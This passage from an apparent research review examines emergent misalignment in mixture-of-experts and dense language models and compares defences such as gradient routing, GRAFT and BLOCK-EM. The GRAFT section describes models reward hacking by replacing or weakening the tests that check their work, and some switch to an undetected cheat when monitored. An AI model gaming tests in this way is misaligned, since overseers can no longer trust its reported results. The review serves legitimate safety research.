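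The table shows how much lower the average score was after insecure code than after secure code. An asterisk marks a statistically significant loss of alignment.

| Model | Type | Total parameters | Active parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Sparse | 671B | 37B | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Sparse | 671B | 37B | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | Sparse | 235B | 22B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
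| gpt-oss-120b | Sparse | 117B | 5.1B | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Dense | 70B | 70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Dense | 70B | 70B | 0.33 | −0.37 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Sparse | 30B | 3B | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Sparse | 30B | 3B | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Sparse | 21B | 3.6B | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Dense | 8B | 8B | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dense | 8B | 8B | 0.07 | no data |
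| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Dense | 4B | 4B | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both mixture-of-experts models, became misaligned with both seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that size matters more than architecture. Four of the seven sparse models showed a significant misalignment effect with at least one seed, compared with one of the five dense models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reports the same result for Qwen3-235B using the questions from Betley and colleagues, so that result doesn't depend on one set of prompts.

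The results also conflict with a simple link between sparsity and containment. Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B-Instruct both select 8 of 128 experts, but only the larger model became misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1 selects 8 of 256, making it sparser than any model in the workshop study, yet it lost the most alignment.

The experiment shows that having many experts is not enough to prevent emergent misalignment, but it does not establish that sparsity makes models more vulnerable. It included no dense model above 70 billion parameters, so the largest sparse models have no dense counterpart. The automatic scores are also imperfect, since Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1-mini agreed only moderately on a sample of 100 completions.

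### Size and active parameters

Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of 0.67 between total parameters and loss of alignment across the 12 open models and GPT-4o. They assume 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o, an outside estimate. They acknowledge that the correlation could be due to the largest models or to differences between model families.

Active parameter count separates the open models nearly as well. Five use at least 22 billion parameters per token, and four of these became misaligned on at least one seed. Of the seven that use 8 billion or fewer, only Qwen3-30B-Base did. The small sparse models may therefore stay aligned for the same reason as dense models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. Nemotron-3-Nano, with about 3 billion active parameters, would also belong in this group.

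Model size alone cannot explain emergent misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, using narrow datasets other than insecure code. The larger, dense Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct showed it at a rate of only about 4–6% after fine-tuning on insecure code, according to a reader's comment on the paper.

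### The training data

Llama-3.3-70B, a dense model, illustrates how much the training data matters. It did not become misaligned in Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code test, but in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. The two studies used different prompts and judges, but those differences probably don't fully explain such a large gap. If the model had been sparse, it would have been easy to credit its experts for the insecure-code result.

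When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the 12 open models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 became significantly misaligned, including gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-Instruct. These two had shown no effect from insecure code, so their resistance does not extend to every narrow dataset. Many of the test sentences concern safety and harm, which are close to the medical training data, so this result does not measure spread alone.

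Schreiber and Goldstein measured truthfulness, which is further from the medical task, with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false answers. After medical training, scores fell significantly in four of the seven sparse models and three of the five dense ones, so the two architectures were about equally vulnerable on this measure.

### Earlier assistant and safety training

The models also differ in their assistant training. For two of the sparse architectures, Schreiber and Goldstein tested both a base model and an assistant-trained version. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost 3.7 points on average, twice as much as its base model. With Qwen3-30B, only the base model showed a significant loss. Earlier training can therefore make a large difference even when the architecture is the same, though with two seeds, some of the difference may be noise.

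Models that started out more aligned lost more alignment when trained on insecure code. But starting alignment did not predict the gap between the effects of training on insecure and secure code, which is how Schreiber and Goldstein define emergent misalignment. Starting alignment may predict sensitivity to fine-tuning in general.

Strong safety training could still help explain the result for gpt-oss-20b. Kim and colleagues undid most of that training with 500 harmful examples, but those examples trained the harmful behaviour directly, whereas a model fine-tuned on insecure code has to generalise from it to other kinds of harmful behaviour.

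### Learning rate, training length and adapters

DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant misalignment up to the eighth of about 40 training steps. By then, it had already learned 93% of the narrow task with one seed and 100% with the other. Someone who stopped training there might have concluded that its experts had contained the misalignment. Across the runs in which insecure code caused misalignment, models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last checkpoint that showed no significant misalignment.

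Learning rate also affects misalignment. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate, it kept 97.7% of its performance on the insecure-code task but lost about three quarters of its misalignment. They set each open model's learning rate separately using a scaling rule, so a difference between two of these models could partly reflect their learning rates.

Some fine-tuning tools don't put adapters on the experts, which could also explain low rates in sparse models. It can't explain the Nemotron result, because the LoRA run trained 883 million parameters, far more than attention-only adapters would have, and full fine-tuning gave similar rates.

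Full fine-tuning also makes strict expert isolation an unlikely explanation for the Nemotron result, because attention and the other shared weights could change. If experts helped, they must have taken up enough of the learning that the shared weights changed less, or caused those weights to change in ways that affected other subjects less.

### Why a low rate doesn't identify the cause

A model may give few misaligned answers because it learned to write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned, which can also happen in a dense model. A low rate of misaligned answers is therefore evidence of containment by experts only if similar training makes a dense model broadly misaligned.

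Rates from different studies are also a poor substitute for a matched control. The Nemotron researchers compared their 0.6% rate of misaligned answers with the 20% that Betley and colleagues reported for GPT-4o. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the GPT-4o experiment with the original eight questions, they classified 7.5% of answers as misaligned. That is still far above Nemotron's rate, but the size of the gap depends on how researchers ask the questions and score the answers.

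A model can also change considerably inside while its rate of harmful answers stays low. Suppose again that the probability of a harmful answer is $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$, with a score of −7 in the original model. If fine-tuning a dense model adds 5.6 to the score on unrelated questions, the rate of harmful answers rises from 0.1% to 20%. If only half of that increase reaches unrelated questions in a sparse model, the rate is 1.5%, and the model would look almost unaffected. Similarly, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o became more active before any misaligned answers appeared.

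The test questions may also miss the contexts in which a model misbehaves. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and helpful, honest and harmless answers. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix. With a system prompt about coding, the figure was 25%. For GPT-4.1, the figures were at most 2.1% on standard questions and 43.3% with the coding prompt at the 90% mix.

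A sparse model could behave this way because coding prompts activate the experts that learned from insecure code. The researchers also found the effect in DeepSeek-V3.1, which is sparse, but none of these results show that experts cause it, because a dense model could learn the same dependence on context through its attention and feed-forward weights. To test whether experts cause the effect, researchers would need to change the routing while keeping the prompt the same.

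### What a matched comparison would need

The cleanest test would start with a dense model and make a sparse version by copying the feed-forward block in each layer into several experts. Because the experts start out identical, the sparse model initially computes the same outputs as the dense one, provided the routing weights sum to one. Both models would then get the same further pretraining, so that the experts could specialise, followed by the same assistant and safety training. This would remove differences in model family and earlier training data.

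A sparse model and its dense parent would still differ in capacity. With two full-sized experts per token, the sparse model has more active parameters, and even more in total. The experiment therefore needs a third model with the same experts but random routing, so that every expert processes tokens from every domain. This model would have the same total and active parameters as the ordinary sparse model, but its experts would not be separated by content. If only the ordinary sparse model kept the disposition from spreading, content-based routing would be the likely reason. If both sparse models did, the extra parameters would be a better explanation.

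All three models would need fine-tuning on the same narrow datasets, and on a harmless version of each dataset as a control. Insecure code would be a poor choice for small models, because it often misaligns them too little to test containment. Distinguishing a 0.3% rate of misaligned answers from a 0.6% rate with the usual 80% power takes nearly 8,000 answers per model, while distinguishing 10% from 20% takes about 200. The experiment would also need several random seeds, because more answers from one training run don't show how much the result varies between runs.

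Researchers should compare sparse and dense models when they perform equally well on held-out examples of the narrow task, because equal numbers of training steps would not be enough to match them. Zhang and colleagues found that, in Qwen2.5 and Phi-4, lower loss on the narrow training data generally went with less harmless answers to unrelated questions. A sparse model that learned more slowly could therefore seem to spread the fine-tuning less after the same number of steps. Researchers should also report results throughout training, in case the models' ranking changes later, and measure general ability, because, as Domingues and colleagues point out, lost capability can look like misalignment in evaluations.

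The adapters should go on the same kinds of weights in all three models, with separate runs for attention alone, feed-forward blocks alone, and both. If the experts limit how far fine-tuning spreads, the ordinary sparse model's advantage should be largest when only the feed-forward blocks can change, and should disappear when only attention can.

Finally, the researchers could route unrelated questions through the experts that changed most in fine-tuning. If the original routing had been keeping those questions away from the changed experts, harmful answers should become more common. Repeating this with the same questions and experts in the model trained on harmless data would show how much of the increase came from the unusual routing alone.

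## Training and design methods that restrict the shared routes

Freezing the shared weights and the router prevents fine-tuning from storing anything in them. But freezing also kept BAR's mathematics expert from improving through reinforcement learning, and it does not restrict what a changed expert passes on through attention. Some newer methods let the shared weights learn from most of the data, but not from examples labelled as unwanted. Others divide attention among experts, fix the choice of experts in advance, or penalise particular changes in the residual stream. Most of the tests used dense models, so applying their results to mixture-of-experts models is partly inference.

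### Choosing which weights learn from which data

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to let all weights take part in a prediction while only some of them learn from it. In its simplest form, the developer sets aside a removable part of the model, $\theta_F$, and calls the rest $\theta_R$. With $c=1$ for a labelled example and $c=0$ for any other, one training step changes the weights by

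$$\Delta\theta_R = -\eta\,(1-c)\,\nabla_{\theta_R}L, \qquad \Delta\theta_F = -\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_F}L$$

After training, the developer deletes $\theta_F$ and measures how much of the unwanted ability remains. The developer then briefly retrains the model on the unwanted data to test whether the ability is gone or only hidden.

Gradient routing is more useful when some unwanted examples are unlabeled, because a developer with complete labels could leave those examples out of training. Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories about forests and trees, which made up a fifth of the data. When all the labels were available, filtering out the tree stories was the method most robust to retraining. When some were missing, gradient routing removed more of this ability than filtering did, but the model also got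 worse at predicting other stories.

They attribute this to absorption, in which the removable part learns features from the labelled examples and then uses them on similar examples without labels, leaving less for the other weights to learn. The toy model with a shared vector $s$ and an expert vector $e$ shows how this could work. Let $e$ be the removable part, and let both vectors contribute to the output on every copy of $x_A$. A labelled copy moves only $e$. An unlabelled copy moves both vectors, but only in proportion to the remaining error, which $e$ has already reduced. If a fraction $p$ of the copies have labels, in random order, plain gradient descent ends with the shared vector supplying

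$$\frac{1-p}{2-p}$$

of the output. With half of the copies labelled, this is a third, so deleting $e$ removes two thirds of what the model learned. Filtering out the labelled half would remove nothing in the end, because $s$ would learn the whole output from the other half.

Absorption requires the removable part to be active on unlabelled examples, which is hard to reconcile with expert isolation. Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, an earlier design that processes each domain's text using only that domain's expert. Unlabelled tree stories went to the expert for ordinary stories, which learned to predict them. Unless every tree story was labelled, deleting the tree expert improved the model's predictions of tree stories. Strict separation during training therefore makes the result depend heavily on the labels.

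### Leakage when labels are missing

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) changes the original method's masking rule, which usually blocked gradients at a layer's activations and still let some matrices outside the removable part learn from labelled data. The new version, SGTM, calculates all gradients normally and then sets those for $\theta_R$, the parameters outside the removable part, to zero. It also switches off the removable part on some examples known to be harmless, so that the rest of the model learns to work without it.

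SGTM was tested on a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories, with the aim of removing the Spanish. The removable part had one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward neurons in each layer. Leakage was measured by training ordinary models on the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish, and finding the amount that gave the same Spanish loss as the SGTM model after its removable part was deleted. When 20% of the Spanish data had no label, the SGTM model processed 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but retained only as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the labels missing, and it decreased as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters.

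These percentages probably understate the leakage, because a model learns much more from the first million tokens of a new language than from the hundredth million. The missing labels were also random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss the same kinds of example repeatedly. The embeddings could learn from all the Spanish data, so one shared route stayed open in this test.

A second test used SGTM to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model, using Wikipedia articles labeled by an existing topic classifier. Fine-tuning took 350 steps to restore that knowledge, the same number as for a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental articles. It took only 50 steps when a standard unlearning method had suppressed the knowledge after training. SGTM needed about 5–6% more compute to reach the same general performance.

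*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to several removable modules and models of up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, adds one small feed-forward module per sensitive domain to each layer of a dense model. Text from a domain always trains that domain's module, but it trains the shared weights only with a set probability, which was 50% in an experiment with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM therefore reduces the storage of domain knowledge in the shared weights but doesn't prevent it.

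Even so, deleting a module from the 800-million-parameter GRAM model removed knowledge of that module's domain about as well as filtering the domain's data out of training. The result also held after fine-tuning on 512 sequences from the removed domain. When half of the data had no labels, GRAM trained on the unlabelled half with all modules active, and deletion then removed knowledge of the sensitive domains much better than filtering did.

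A model retains some ability in a deleted domain because related text teaches some of the same things. Roland and colleagues measure this by comparing each model's loss with the learning curve of an ordinary model trained on everything. In a small test on story topics, the GRAM model without the module for one topic did as well on that topic as the ordinary model had 61% of the way through training. The filtered model did as well as the ordinary model had at 65%.

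GRAM, the method in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, has no learned router and doesn't switch modules from token to token, although the paper's conference abstract calls it a gradient-routed mixture of experts. SGTM's tests didn't use a mixture-of-experts model. To use gradient routing in such a model, a developer would probably have to keep the removable expert active on all unlabelled training data. Otherwise, the unwanted examples that the router sent to other experts would train those experts, as in DEMix.

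### Removing a disposition learned in fine-tuning

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied gradient routing to reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the developer did not intend, for instance by altering a test instead of solving the problem. Reward hacking here is a disposition acquired in fine-tuning, whereas languages and virology are knowledge the models learned in pretraining.

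GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two small adapters to each feed-forward block, one to keep and one to delete. A monitor flags some of the answers in which the model cheats. Flagged answers train only the removable adapter, with doubled gradients, and all other answers train both adapters. The monitor never changes the reward, so training gives the model no incentive to hide its cheating. GRAFT also adjusts the Adam optimiser, which would otherwise cancel the doubling.

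Ward and colleagues trained the dense Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which the model returns both a solution and the code that tests it. Their monitor detected only one way of cheating, replacing the test with one that always passes. When they used the monitor to penalise cheating, the model stopped replacing the test but learned to remove a rule from it instead, in about 26% of answers. With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of answers while both adapters were active. After they deleted the removable adapter, all cheating fell nearly to zero, and when the model had no opportunity to cheat, it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. Training both adapters on every answer and then deleting one left cheating at about 22%, so deletion alone doesn't explain the result.

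The experiment provides little evidence about absorption, however, because the undetected kinds of cheating never became common during GRAFT training. The model was already getting reward from the detected kind, so training put little pressure on it to learn another.

A second experiment, with the dense Qwen3-32B, avoided this problem because it used supervised training on a fixed set of coding transcripts. Half of them contained reward hacking, and only a fifth of those had a label. Ward and colleagues instructed the trained models to cheat on 99 new tasks. The GRAFT model never did, while the untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on roughly 30%. Without the gradient masks, the rate was about 80%. When the prompt didn't ask for cheating, most methods produced little of it, and the differences between them were unclear. Each method had only one training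 run.

Discarding GRAFT's removable adapter can also remove useful skills, because ordinary answers train both adapters. To limit this, GRAFT also trains the model with only the permanent adapter active, usually on tasks that offer no chance to cheat. In two of six toy environments tested with a much smaller model, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero without this extra training.

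GRAFT could plausibly be used against emergent misalignment if a monitor flagged some of the bad medical advice in a dataset, but Ward and colleagues did not test this. GRAFT would remove the misaligned disposition from every subject, including medicine. The adapter acts on every token, and its effects still propagate, until the developer deletes it.

### Dividing attention among experts

BAR averages the attention weights of its domain models. Zhang, Gritsch and colleagues (2024) avoid this averaging in *BAM! Just Like That*. They train dense copies of one model on code, law and mathematics, then turn both the feed-forward blocks and the attention layers of the copies into experts. In one version, each attention expert has its own query, key, value and output matrices. In the other, the experts have separate query and output matrices but share the keys and values, so the model runs more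 efficiently.

Separate attention improved the merged model. With 590-million-parameter starting models and the same training data, average perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 10.72 with averaged attention, as in Branch-Train-MiX. It was 10.32 with shared keys and values and 9.70 with fully separate attention. Averaging therefore loses some of what the copies learned in their attention layers.

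In BAM, which is not designed for isolation, every token uses all the attention experts, with weights set by a second router. Whatever the code model stored in its attention therefore still affects the processing of a medical question, though the router may give it a low weight. Zhang and colleagues report that using all the attention experts was critical for beating Branch-Train-MiX. BAM still averages the embeddings and normalisation weights.

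A stricter design could select a single attention expert for each token, but information would still pass between tokens as it does through shared attention. If a changed feed-forward expert shifts the normalised vector at position $s$ by $v$, a head in attention expert $e$, selected at position $t$ with routing weight $g_{te}$, adds an extra $g_{te}\,a^{e}_{ts}W_O^{e}W_V^{e}v$ to the residual stream at $t$. Splitting the attention parameters among experts limits where fine-tuning can store a change, but each token can still attend to all earlier tokens.

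If each attention expert has its own key and value matrices, an expert selected at position $t$ must compute a key and a value for every earlier position it can attend to, including those holding tokens from other domains. Its matrices therefore learn from those tokens. To stop propagation between domains completely, a developer would have to prevent tokens in one domain from attending to tokens in another. The model could then no longer use the user's earlier account of an allergy when answering a cooking question.

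### Tying experts to a declared task

To make routing less dependent on changes in the stream, a developer can train the router to follow a task label. A simple loss for a prompt from task $k$ is

$$L_{\text{route}} = -\sum_t \ln p_{tk}$$

where $p_{tk}$ is the router's probability at position $t$ for the expert reserved for that task. The loss is small only if the router prefers this expert at every token.

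Cloud and colleagues combined such training with gradient routing in a small reinforcement learning task. Their agent moved on a 5 × 5 grid with one wanted and one unwanted destination, and its network had an expert for each. When an episode's destination was known, they trained only the matching expert and taught the gate to select it. With destinations known in 5% of episodes, the expert for the wanted destination, used alone, performed about as well as other methods did with six times as many labels.

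*A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer can send each of several simple tasks to its own expert. Each task consists of sentence patterns and a table of facts, such as cities and their countries. Attention separates the pattern from the subject, and the router uses the pattern to choose the expert. In experiments on synthetic data, a loss based on task labels matched tasks to experts much more clearly than standard losses did.

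The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. The proof also relies on shared attention to distinguish the tasks, so updating that attention could change the routing. A disposition such as giving harmful advice also has no characteristic sentence pattern.

Even in this simple setting, token-by-token routing has another difficulty because the first words of a sentence may not identify the task. Two of the example patterns are "X is in Y" and "X is spoken widely in Y". A sentence that begins "English is" could follow either one, so a router that uses only the pattern cannot yet identify the task. If the user, the operator or a separate classifier specifies the task first, the model can use the same experts for every token.

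Choosing experts once for a whole prompt makes it much easier for a text to avoid the changed experts, which is the condition for the exact guarantee. In the earlier example of token-by-token routing, only 0.7% of texts avoided all ten changed experts. Suppose instead that a classifier wrongly assigns 1% of off-domain prompts to the changed experts. The other 99% then avoid those experts, however long the prompts are. The misassigned prompts may be affected more, because they use the changed experts throughout.

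A fixed choice of experts also prevents routing drift, as long as fine-tuning does not change the classifier. If the choice covers earlier turns too, it prevents propagation within any conversation that uses no changed expert. Fine-tuning can still store information in the shared weights unless the developer freezes them.

GRAM comes close to this arrangement in use, since the operator switches modules on or off for a whole deployment. Requests that need several domains are less of a problem than one might expect. According to Roland and colleagues, virology performance was the same with all four modules active as with the virology module alone, although training had never activated two modules together. By contrast, summing several LoRA adapters worsened performance in every category. Roland and colleagues have not yet worked out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant, so there is no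 evidence on how well the modules would contain a disposition learned in fine-tuning.

### Penalising misalignment features during training

*BLOCK-EM* limits what the shared residual stream carries, regardless of which weights produce it. The method compares the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a dense model, with a version misaligned by training on bad financial advice. From the sparse autoencoder features at layer 20 that changed most between the two models, it selects 20. Each selected feature's direction must cause misalignment when added to the original model and reduce it when subtracted from the misaligned one.

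Fine-tuning then starts again from the original model with an extra penalty. For features that rise with misalignment, the total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \max\left(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\right)^2\right]$$

where $z_k$ is the feature's activity in the model under training, $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activity in the original model on the same text, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Features that fall with misalignment have the opposite sign. The penalty is zero as long as a feature does not move in the harmful direction.

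After one pass of ordinary fine-tuning on the financial data, 40% of answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned. A penalty strength of 1,000 reduced this to 21%, and a strength of 100,000 reduced it to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 worked better, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% with almost no loss of coherence. Penalising randomly chosen features didn't have this effect.

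The same 20 features also worked for other kinds of training data. Averaged over six domains, an intermediate penalty reduced misalignment on unrelated prompts by 93%, while the bad advice the models had been trained to give became only about 4% less frequent. This is confinement in the strict sense, because the harmful behaviour remains in its own domain and mostly disappears elsewhere. The result also supports the idea that narrow solutions exist but training reaches them only when something favours them. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues had not found one by trying different learning-rate schedules on one dataset.

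Misalignment returned with longer training even under strong penalties. Freezing the layers after layer 20 didn't prevent this, so the model did not need to change those layers to get around the penalty. Misalignment disappeared when the researchers replaced the layer-20 vector with the original model's as the model generated each token. The harmful signal was therefore still passing through layer 20, probably in features outside the selected set. They searched again and found more features there that could cause misalignment, and penalising both sets kept the misalignment rate lower during long training.

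These results suggest that penalising a few features blocks one way for a model to learn a disposition, but an optimiser with enough time can find others. A mixture-of-experts model could have another gap because the penalty applies only to the answers in the training data. An update could send unrelated prompts to different experts without activating any of the penalised features on the training text. SafeMoE and RASA constrain routing directly, but only for the harmful requests or jailbreaks that the developer provides.

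### Other defences during fine-tuning

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compare four defences that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models:

- A KL penalty keeps the model's next-token probabilities close to those of a safe reference model.
- A distance penalty keeps its internal features close to the reference.
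- Preventative steering adds an "evil" persona direction during training, so that the weights have less need to learn it, and removes the direction afterwards.
- Interleaving mixes examples from a general instruction dataset into the training data.

Each defence was judged on whether it prevented broad misalignment, still allowed the narrow behaviour, left harmless tasks learnable and kept answers coherent. Interleaving general examples with the training data worked best overall when those examples were chosen by how much their perplexity differed between an aligned and a misaligned model.

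The toy model suggests why, because adding $x_B$ to the training data with a target of 0 forces training to reach the narrow solution, even when both inputs use the same shared weights. BAR's results are consistent with this, since adding general conversation data to its mathematics training restored much of the lost chat ability.

*BLOCK-EM* reports that its method balances safety and performance on the trained task better than a KL penalty, preventative steering, steering at inference time, or prompts that explicitly request the bad behaviour during training. It did not test interleaving, so it's unclear which method would do better. The two could also be combined, because interleaving changes the training data while *BLOCK-EM* changes the loss.

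### Methods and routes

In the table, "selection" means that changes in the stream or the router alter which experts a token uses.

| Method | Storage in shared weights | Propagation to other tokens | Selection | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing shared weights and router | Closed | Open | Open to changes from earlier experts | Mixture-of-experts models |
| SGTM | Closed for labelled data, except embeddings in the language test; small leakage without labels | Closed only by deletion | No router | Dense models, up to 254M |
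| GRAM | Reduced | Closed when the module is off | Closed; the operator chooses | Dense models with added modules, up to 5B |
| GRAFT | Original weights frozen; the permanent adapter can learn from unflagged cheating | Closed only by deletion | No router | Dense models, up to 32B |
| BAM | Reduced for attention; other shared weights averaged | Open | Open, with a second router | Merged models from 590M and 2B starting models |
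| Task-based routing loss | Open | Open | Reduced | Synthetic tasks |
| Experts fixed for a whole conversation | Open unless frozen | Closed if it uses no changed expert | Closed if the classifier stays fixed | GRAM is the closest example |
| SafeMoE and RASA | Open | Open | Reduced for the prompts used | Mixture-of-experts models |
| BLOCK-EM | Open | Reduced for selected features at one layer | Open | Dense models, 1B to 8B |
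| Interleaving general data | Reduced where the examples cover the behaviour | Reduced in the same way | Not controlled directly | Emergent misalignment datasets |
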